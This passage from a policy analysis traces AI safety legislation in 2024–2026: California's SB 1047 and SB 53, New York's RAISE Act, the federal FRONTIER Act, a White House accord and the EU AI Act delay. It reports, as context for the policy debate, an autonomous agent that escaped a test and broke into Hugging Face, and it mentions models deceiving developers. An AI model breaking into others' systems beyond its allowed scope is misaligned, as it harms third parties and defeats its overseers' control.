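The two sides disagreed just as much about what the bill would cost. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, publicised an analysis predicting that substantial parts of California's AI industry would shut down or leave. In a June 2024 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements "not onerous", partly because they affected only models that cost over $100 million to train. The bill never took effect, so neither claim could be tested.

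The California legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also thought it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the model was used for something risky. He accepted that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

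He was clearly thinking about the industry too. He opens his message by stating that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California. Encina Advisors (2024), in an analysis that CalChamber publicised, took the same figure from a Forbes list of promising private AI companies.

### A panel with a sceptic among its leaders

Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted experts to help the state write better rules (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The group's leaders were Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

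Li was a contentious choice because she had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had founded an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that fought the bill. That history also meant that her support for any regulation would be harder to dismiss as a safety campaigner's. Bengio, a supporter of the bill, reviewed a draft of the group's report. So did Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that AI's capabilities alone will determine its effects. Rishi Bommasani, who later co-wrote with Narayanan, was one of the report's two lead writers.

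The group had little formal independence. Newsom chose its leaders, it had no continuing role, and no law required him to respond to its advice. Its members instead had the protection of secure jobs and reputations elsewhere.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March, revised it after collecting comments, and released the final version on June 17, 2025. They reviewed existing research instead of running experiments, and drew lessons from three histories: the early design of the internet, tobacco companies' suppression of research, and oil companies' internal forecasts of climate change.

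Bommasani and colleagues counted modelling, adversarial testing and historical comparison as the empirical evidence Newsom had demanded. They rejected using his demand as a reason to wait until AI had done serious harm, pointing out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. They also reported that signs of danger had grown since their March draft. In one test, an OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists.

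The experts recommended more transparency, third-party assessments, whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system. They summed up this approach as "trust but verify" and took no position on any bill.

### What survived in SB 53

The California Senate had already passed an early version of Wiener's SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, but that version dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the duties on AI developers in July 2025, after the report, so senators' views on those duties can't be inferred from the unanimous vote. Newsom signed the finished bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

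The table compares SB 1047 as the legislature passed it with SB 53 in its final form.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| **Models and companies covered** | Over 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 calculations; most duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| **Testing** | Test before release, and keep records that let others repeat the tests | Publish how the company assesses catastrophic risk, and summarise the results at each release |
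| **Release** | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| **Shutdown** | Must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| **Audits** | Every year from 2026 | None; the company describes its use of outside assessors |
| **Liability** | The attorney general could seek damages as well as fines | No new liability for harm |
| **Disclosure** | Safety protocol and audit report, with redactions | Safety framework and a report on each model, with redactions |
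| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Whistleblowers** | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on safety risks |
| **Highest fine** | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| **Updating the rules** | State agency, with the expert board's approval | State technology department advises the legislature each year |

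The fines differ even more than the table shows. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $1 billion on training could have owed $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for another. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation regardless of the model's cost, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to face the law's full duties. However, SB 1047 reserved its largest fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, whereas a company can be fined under SB 53 for failing to publish a document.

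SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. But the company decides what to promise in the framework, and can weaken it later by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. A cautious company therefore takes on stricter legal duties than a careless one, which gives both a reason to promise less.

Several official analyses of SB 53 estimate the cost to the state, but none estimates the cost to developers. In August 2025, when the bill still included audits, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff. Planning the computing cluster would cost another $2.5 million. After lawmakers cut the audits and moved the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, a floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025) put that office's costs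 in the low millions of dollars a year. The cuts therefore saved the state little or nothing and mainly reduced the burden on companies.

### The report's contribution and the bargaining

Most of what SB 53 shares with the report was already in SB 1047, including published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The panel's main contribution was to show which parts of SB 1047 a group with very different views could support. The panel said much less about the parts that had frightened developers most, such as the ban on risky releases and the liability for harm, and Wiener left those out of SB 53.

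Some details trace more directly to the report. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed amendments based on the report's recommendations, and Wiener agreed to them. The amendments would require developers to disclose the thresholds at which they considered a model dangerous, and the state to publish anonymous summaries of incidents. Yearly independent audits would begin in 2030, once enough auditors were available.

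The companies then bargained for changes to the bill. The same committee's September analysis lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Lawmakers dropped the audits first. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, and let companies keep their assessments of internally used models out of public view. The committee noted that the audits had matched the panel's emphasis on independent evaluation. The match was imperfect, because the panel had mostly praised assessment by large numbers of outside researchers, while the audits would have had a hired firm check compliance once a year. Still, the audits were the most expensive measure anyone had drawn from the report, and the panel's support for independent evaluation was not enough to keep them in the bill.

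That committee had approved the version with audits 10 to 0, with five members not voting, and it approved the version without them 12 to 1, so its members hadn't been the obstacle to audits. The pressure to drop them more likely came from the companies and from the knowledge that Newsom had already vetoed one bill.

Another late change, which matters more after the events of 2026, narrowed what companies must report. The July version required them to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The final law requires a report only if the access leads to death or injury, and it applies the same condition to loss of control over a model. A separate rule covers models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. A company may therefore not have to report that its model broke into someone else's computers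 during a test if nobody was hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of a model acting on its own, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Lawmakers bargained away part of the duty to report near-misses, which are much of the evidence that could persuade the public that costly rules are worthwhile.

Opponents also cited the report. CalChamber and two technology trade groups accurately quoted its warning against thresholds based on a company's size, since small developers can build powerful models. Lawmakers had gone against that warning by adding a revenue threshold of $100 million and then raising it to $500 million. Members of the British Parliament used their climate committee similarly, with each side citing whatever helped its case.

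### Did the panel or the price win the signature?

There is a reasonable case that the panel made SB 53 easier to pass. Newsom had publicly made evidence his condition for signing a bill, and the experts he picked told him that the evidence justified acting. A second veto would have meant rejecting a bill based on his own panel's work. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release issued while Newsom was deciding, Senator Scott Wiener described SB 53 as enacting the panel's recommendations, though he conceded that its report endorsed no specific legislation. Anthropic also cited the panel in its letter supporting the bill.

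The same letter contains some of the best evidence for the other explanation. Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. By then, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had all adopted similar safety policies. A law that mostly requires companies to continue their existing practices adds little to their costs, although it stops competitors from quietly dropping those practices.

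Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 also suggest that SB 53's less costly requirements explain his support better than the panel does. His main complaint was that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, so if anything the complaint applies more strongly to SB 53. The panel may have eased this concern a little by accepting that computing power could serve as a first filter for deciding which developers deserve scrutiny. But Newsom had also objected to strict standards for harmless uses, and SB 53's looser standards largely resolved that objection.

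The two explanations overlap, because the panel probably helped lower the bill's cost to the industry. Its focus on transparency gave Wiener a respectable reason to drop his most demanding proposals, and supporters could present the result as expert advice instead of a retreat. We can't tell from the California record whether Newsom would have signed the same modest bill without a report. He might well have, since signing it gave him a law to point to at little cost to the industry.

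### New York got there without one

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, days before the California panel published its final report. New York had not set up a panel of its own. The act prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required them to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The California committee's comparison of the bills also lists yearly independent audits as a requirement of the act, but it links to an earlier draft.

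Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, and the legislature adopted the changes in early 2026. The amended act does not ban risky releases or require audits. It covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, with maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. It is stricter than California's law in some ways, since it keeps the 72-hour deadline and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

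| Bill | Did the state's own panel report first? | Main duties | What the governor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | No | Testing, audits, shutdown, ban on risky releases | Vetoed it |
| RAISE Act as first passed, 2025 | No | Safeguards, ban on risky releases | Insisted on changes |
| RAISE Act as amended | No | Disclosure and incident reports | Signed it |
| SB 53, 2025 | Yes | Disclosure and incident reports | Signed it |

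Both laws that survived imposed low costs, and only California's had an expert panel behind it. So a state doesn't need its own panel to pass a disclosure law, though low costs do look necessary in these cases. However, Hochul borrowed from California's SB 53, which the panel had helped to shape, so the panel may have made New York's law easier to pass too.

No strict bill in the table reached a governor with a panel's support. The July version of SB 53 would have come closest if it had kept the audits. One veto and one rewritten bill are also weak evidence, and opinion was changing in the meantime. AI models became much more capable between 2024 and 2025, which could have made both governors more willing to sign a bill.

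In both states the legislature was willing to pass the more expensive bill without a panel. This is some evidence against the idea that legislators mainly need an expert body to reassure them. A panel on frontier AI may be more useful for persuading a governor or president, who can stop a bill alone and gets most of the blame if an industry leaves.

### The international bodies

The panels that advise governments on AI across borders have more members than California's did, and mostly less connection to any particular law.

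| Body | Members | What it can do | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts, led by Bengio | Summarise the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks | None |
| EU scientific panel | Independent experts; the European Commission sought 60 | Advise the EU's AI Office and issue formal alerts about models | Indirect, since an alert can lead the Commission to act |
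| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts, appointed in February 2026 | Publish yearly summaries that don't prescribe policy | None |

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The report identifies where its experts disagree about the evidence. It makes no policy recommendations, which helps experts who disagree about regulation work on it together but also makes its influence hard to trace.

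The International AI Safety Report's influence is easiest to see in California. Bommasani and colleagues based their account of AI's risks directly on the 2025 edition and adopted its "evidence dilemma": acting early may waste effort, while waiting for proof may leave no time to act. The Assembly committee's analyses of SB 53 then quoted the same passage to legislators. The international panel thus informed a state panel, which informed a law, though that law required little beyond disclosure.

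The UN panel is newer and further from legislation. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI and requires its reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It was due to present its first report to a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026. Like the UN's climate science panel, it might slowly change what governments accept as fact, but its members have served for less than a year, which is hardly enough time to have led to a law. American opposition will also make its conclusions less useful to legislators in Washington, where most rules for the leading developers would have to be made.

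The EU's scientific panel has the most power of the three. If it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The European Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model, and require its developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market. As with Britain's Climate Change Committee, elected or appointed officials still make the decisions, but an alert is harder to ignore than general advice because it concerns one identified model. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026. So far, no alert appears to have led to a withdrawal or other costly order.

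### A costly mandate, but not a panel's

The EU already has rules that cost developers more than SB 53 does. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The fine for a violation can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit would be $600 million, which is 600 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

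The EU's governments and Parliament agreed on those duties in 2023 and 2024, before the scientific panel existed, and no other panel secured them. The Commission then asked independent experts, including Bengio, to lead the drafting of a code of practice explaining how companies could comply. They published it in July 2025. The duties are mandatory, so a company that refuses to sign the voluntary code must show another way of meeting them. The experts influenced costs by deciding what counted as adequate testing.

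In Europe, the legislature had already made the main duties binding, so experts were arguing only about how to carry them out. In California, the experts reported first, and any costly recommendation then had to remain after negotiation with the companies that would pay for it. People surveyed in seven European countries in 2017 wanted much the same division of work as Europe's, with experts designing and carrying out policy.

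By late 2026, no expert panel had clearly persuaded a legislature to pass a costly AI safety mandate that it didn't already want. California's panel helped produce a disclosure law and probably made it easier for Governor Newsom to sign. The panel's best chance to do more was an audit requirement, but opponents' objections led to its removal within two months of a committee adding it.

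## Why do legislatures hold back when public support is high?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring frontier AI developers to test, audit or secure their models. Large majorities of Americans wanted such rules, and members of both parties had written bills.

The most serious attempt began on June 4, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They split it up because a single bill could have gone to eight House committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 bills from the package had cleared committee by mid-September and that none had reached the House floor. That count may be too high, because the 11 bills went to different committees and the article specifies only that those sent to the Science Committee had cleared.

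The safety rules for frontier developers went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Instead, the two sponsors diverged. Trahan published a revised outline on November 19, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that she may go ahead without him. On December 4, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could become law.

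### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has begun training a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
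| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed auditor, with a report at least every six months |

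The yearly audit checks whether a company keeps the promises in its framework. The licensed auditor judges whether those promises are good enough, which is harder. California's SB 53 requires neither check. The federal bill would also let regulators set minimum contents for every framework.

A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its expected losses from catastrophe. Suppose an auditor thinks a model would bring $10 billion of benefits and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million, so the model passes. If the chance were 1 in 50, the expected loss would be $20 billion, and the model would fail. Nobody can estimate such chances with much confidence, so a private firm would be using its own judgement to decide a question that is partly about values.

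A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license these firms. An applicant would have to submit its testing methods and its staff's qualifications, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. Panels of experts could advise on granting or revoking licences. The under secretary would have to revoke a firm's licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the firm had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored it. Developers would still choose and hire their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The bill addresses this mainly through conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly report from Congress's auditors on whether the licensed firms are independent.

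The first assessments might begin more than 18 months after the law passed. Regulators would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence was issued to hire someone.

The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through a weapon, a crime committed without human oversight, or a model escaping control. The procedure would go like this:

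1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to decide the matter. The secretary must justify the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings.
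4. The final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts as they then stand.
5. A federal court in Washington can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful.

A suspension could last about four and a half months before the secretary had to justify it again. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

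These limits would considerably improve throughput legitimacy. The bill would also bar the president from restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe by any other means, which might have ruled out an informal request like the one that staggered GPT-5.6's release. But the president can fire the secretary at will. A president who thinks AI catastrophe is a hoax would probably never use the power, and a vindictive one might use it against a company that had offended them.

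Another weakness, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, is that regulators could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If training methods became four times as efficient, a model that now takes 2 × 10^26 calculations would take 5 × 10^25, and its developer could escape the law without making the model any safer.

### A kill switch and a ban

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies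 that refused would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to go much further. In September they announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Their definition, quoted by WLRN, includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". On some readings, AI systems are close to meeting that definition. A bill that might outlaw every leading developer's next product has little chance of passing, but it could make audits look moderate by comparison, as a ban did for standards in the AI Policy Institute's polling.

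### What the Hugging Face hack changed

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agent used an unreleased model and was taking an internal test that prompts models to find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic and Meta later made disclosures of their own.

Until then, Congress had mostly argued about whether federal law should override state laws. Afterwards, members talked much more about models that escape. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after the disclosure. In September, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler cited the hack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask the government's standards institute for ways to track and control AI agents. The hack can't have prompted the FRONTIER Act, because the June draft already contained audits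 and incident reports.

A bill that reaches the agenda because of a dramatic event may not cover that event. The Kill Switch Act, for example, might not have covered the hack. Its definition of an incident excludes red-teaming and other structured testing, and the Act applies to systems that companies offer to others. The agent's escape began in a test, with an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act probably would have required a report, because it counts loss of control as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt.

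The hack also didn't bring any bill to a vote. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), published the week after the disclosure, complained that Washington was treating the break-in as "a giant oopsie". A group of 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson on September 16 to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Johnson had already said on television that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation.

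### The White House accord

President Trump responded on September 29 with an agreement instead of a law, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the term he now wants the government to use for AI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor to check it again, and send the reports to an independent committee of its board. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the monitoring is also meant to ensure that models don't hack other systems.

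On paper this resembles the FRONTIER Act, but it leaves out nearly everything that would make an audit bite.

| | White House accord | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Who approves the auditors** | Not stated | The Commerce Department |
| **What standard they apply** | Not stated; the companies will meet to agree on best practices | Minimum rules set by regulation |
| **Who must see the results** | A committee of the company's board | Regulators, and the public in redacted form |
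| **Penalty for breaking the rules** | None | Up to $1 million per violation for each day |
| **Who can stop a dangerous model** | The company | The company or the commerce secretary |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought it should give people more confidence in the technology. It did commit the companies to outside audits, which they had never accepted as a group, and it was signed ten weeks after the hack, faster than any statute could have been passed. But a company could quietly hire a lenient auditor without breaking any promise in the accord.

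The accord could delay legislation or encourage it. It gives members a reason to wait, and Johnson, who stood beside the president at the event, promised "steady hands" but no bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). However, the accord also includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Six companies have now signed it, and they will find it awkward to tell a committee that controls it describes as critical are unworkable.

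### The votes a bill needs

Majority support, among the public or even in Congress, is often not enough to pass a law. The Speaker largely decides what the House votes on. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. The president can veto a bill, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

These hurdles will still matter in January, when Democrats take over Congress with 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach a final vote. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and, if all 435 House members voted, 31 House Republicans. Winning four Republican senators looks achievable for an audit bill, given how many of these bills have Republican sponsors. It is much harder to find 11 senators and 31 representatives who will defy Trump on a subject he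 cares about.

The administration has opposed even cheap rules. In February 2026 it wrote to Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's state bill that mainly required safety plans and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. One primary is weak evidence, but the president's disapproval evidently didn't stop him from winning.

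The Senate can pass small bills by unanimous consent unless a senator objects. In September, the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy planned to try this with a bill for a kill switch that companies would control themselves. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that anything larger "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably until the new year.

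### Preemption

Even members who agree on audits disagree about whether a federal law should displace state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws it considered onerous, and states threatened to sue.

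The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. The FRONTIER Act is narrower, covering only transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and incident reports, but its ban on state rules has no end date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as the ban's targets.

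Supporters of preempting state AI laws want to spare companies dozens of conflicting rules. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored both versions, as saying America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Opponents reply that the states have acted while Congress stalled. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, rejected the June draft for this reason, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

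The dispute is about whether federal rules are a floor, which states can exceed, or a ceiling, which they cannot. California, for example, gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while New York's law and the FRONTIER Act give them 72 hours. With a federal floor, another state could still require reports within 24 hours, and every company would have to plan for the strictest state. With a ceiling, companies would have one deadline, and no state could shorten it, even after an accident.

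Trahan's November revision changed the federal standard from a ceiling on state rules to a floor, which brought her closer to Lieu, who had said he would reject a ceiling. Obernolte hadn't signed on to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Preemption may not have been the reason, since she had also added audits of AI systems that help build their successors. But uniform rules are the main benefit the bill offers companies in return for its costs. Some of the industry and its Republican allies have little reason to want a federal law without a ceiling, while many Democrats and unions would rather have no law than one with a ceiling. Public opinion does little to settle this dispute, because voters who want audits usually haven't thought about which level of government should be allowed to require them.

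### Committees and lobbies

The number of committees matters because a bill can die in any of them. A bill with an 80% chance in each of eight committees would have about a 17% chance of clearing them all. With two committees, the number LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists for the FRONTIER Act, the chance would be 64%. These figures assume that committees decide independently, which real ones don't, but the difference explains why Obernolte and Trahan broke up their draft, even though that meant steering a dozen bills instead of one.

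An obvious remedy would be a single committee for AI. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has proposed a select committee in the Senate, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wants a joint one with the House. Democrats who are about to become committee chairs have been lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. They also have a respectable argument, since a new committee would start from nothing while theirs already have bills under way.

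Outside groups take advantage of all these stopping points. A company that dislikes audits can ask one chair for another hearing instead of persuading Congress that audits are bad. This favours whoever prefers the present law, which in 2026 has mostly meant the industry, although unions and consumer groups used the same advantage against preemption. Industry lobbying can't fully explain the delay, because two technology trade associations supported the June draft and OpenAI has since backed the FRONTIER Act's audits, though the companies may find it easy to endorse a bill they don't expect to pass.

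### The case for waiting

Legislators who want to go slowly rarely argue that AI is harmless. Their best case, as they might put it, is as follows.

Nobody yet knows which safety measures work. The bills in Congress depend on a computing threshold that may mean little in two years, and Congress is slow to fix its mistakes, while a company can correct a bad internal rule in a week. Companies also have a strong incentive to do so, because customers will leave a firm whose agents break into their systems. Chinese developers are only months behind, and they won't stop for an American audit. If they get ahead, the most powerful models will be under the control of a government that American voters can't remove, and American safety laws won't apply to them. AI is also driving the stock market that pays for many people's retirement, and it may soon find treatments for people who are ill now. Whoever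 is president will control any power to suspend AI development, so people who distrust this administration have reason to hesitate before creating that power.

The last point is strong, and the FRONTIER Act's deadlines and court review only partly address it. The strength of the argument about China depends on the measure. If Chinese models trail by six to twelve months and Chinese developers keep up their pace, a six-week halt would reduce the American lead by between about a tenth and a quarter. An auditor who works inside the company while training continues might not reduce it at all. The objection is strongest against a permanent ban on superintelligence in one country.

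The events of 2026 count against the claim that companies have enough reason to be careful. They had the same reason before July, and their models still broke into other organisations' systems. Hugging Face also bore part of the harm, although it had no say in how OpenAI ran its test.

Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if that evidence will arrive. Much of what Congress would need to know about near-misses and failed safeguards stays inside the companies unless a law requires them to disclose it. Someone who is unsure which measures work therefore has good reason to support incident reports and audits now and to hold off on more drastic powers.

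### What voters reward

A legislator who accepts all of that and wants to prevent a disaster may still get almost no political reward for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared county votes in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in those counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but gave it no detectable reward for spending on preparedness.

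Healy and Malhotra estimated that each $1 spent on disaster preparation prevented about $15 of future damage, yet voters rewarded spending on relief and not on preparation. Washington seems to have responded to that incentive, since it spent about 15 times as much on relief as on preparation over roughly this period.

Similarly, a member of Congress who helps pass an AI audit law gets no credit for the attack it prevents, while one who sends emergency money to hospitals after an attack gets news coverage. An audit law may be even less politically rewarding than flood defences, because it also annoys the companies that have to pay for it.

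Healy and Malhotra studied presidents and floods, so their finding may not apply to legislators regulating software, and their $15 figure can't be carried over to audits. Voters may also have overlooked the spending on preparation because there was so little of it. AI regulation, by contrast, is in the news nearly every day. If voters notice who supports it before any disaster, a legislator could earn credit for the vote itself, regardless of what the law prevents.

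### What legislators think voters want

Some politicians may hold back because they misjudge the public. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 American state politicians in 2012 and 2014 to estimate how many people in their districts held various views on nine issues. They compared the answers with estimates of opinion in those districts. Politicians in both parties considerably overestimated how conservative their voters were. Republicans made larger errors, which exceeded 20 percentage points on some issues.

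Broockman and Skovron think the most likely explanation is that politicians hear from an unrepresentative sample of people. Republican voters had been more likely than others to contact their legislators, especially when the legislator was also a Republican. The people most likely to call a congressional office about AI audit rules work for companies or advocacy groups.

In an Annenberg survey from early 2026 that Hendrix cites, 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, yet a Republican in Congress could easily assume that conservative voters oppose AI regulation in general. Such misjudgement probably explains less of the caution on AI than it did on the issues that Broockman and Skovron studied, because pollsters have published dozens of surveys on AI and members mention them constantly. Some of the caution may also be good judgement. Polls have found wide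 support for rules without measuring what people would give up for them, so a legislator can reasonably doubt that an 80% majority would survive a year of attack advertisements.

A legislator who underestimates public support can learn from a good poll of the district. But persuading one who knows about the support and expects no reward for prevention requires some assurance that voters will remember the issue on election day.

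### Europe postpones its own law

The European Union had already passed its law, the AI Act, so none of the American obstacles can explain what happened there. The Act took effect in stages, and its largest group of duties was due to apply on August 2, 2026. These would require companies to manage risks, keep records and ensure human oversight for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, deciding who gets a loan and marking exams.

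In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, said there would be no pause, but four months later it proposed a delay. Its Digital Omnibus on AI would have started the high-risk duties only once technical standards were ready, with a final deadline. The European Parliament and the member governments preferred fixed dates and agreed on them before the original deadline. The duties now apply to high-risk uses from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The changes also gave existing systems a few more months to start marking AI-generated content, and extended some of the lighter treatment of small firms to slightly larger ones.

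The official reason, which was largely true, was that the bodies writing the technical standards were badly behind and several governments hadn't appointed anyone to enforce the rules. Companies would have had to obey a law without knowing what it required. But the Commission was also trying to cut regulation generally, after Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had argued in a 2024 report that burdensome rules caused part of Europe's weak growth. The American government was pressing the EU to loosen its digital laws too.

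The postponement did not change the main duties on general-purpose models. Those duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained its power to fine developers a year later, both on schedule. So the EU delayed its rules for thousands of ordinary businesses but not those for the few companies that build frontier models.

The frontier rules were easier to keep than the high-risk rules because few European voters or firms had to do anything about them. James Q. Wilson's scheme might suggest the opposite, since the few companies with the most to lose should fight hardest. The most likely explanation is that most frontier developers are American, while the high-risk rules would have burdened banks, manufacturers and hospitals in every member country, each with a government to complain to. A simpler explanation, which probably also contributed, is that independent experts had finished the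 code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, while nobody had finished the standards for high-risk uses.

Because the EU postponed its August 2026 deadline, a European bank that spent money to meet it gained nothing over a rival that ignored it. The next time the EU sets a deadline for an expensive requirement, more companies will wait to see whether the EU keeps to it.

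## What counts as a public mandate for AI safety rules?

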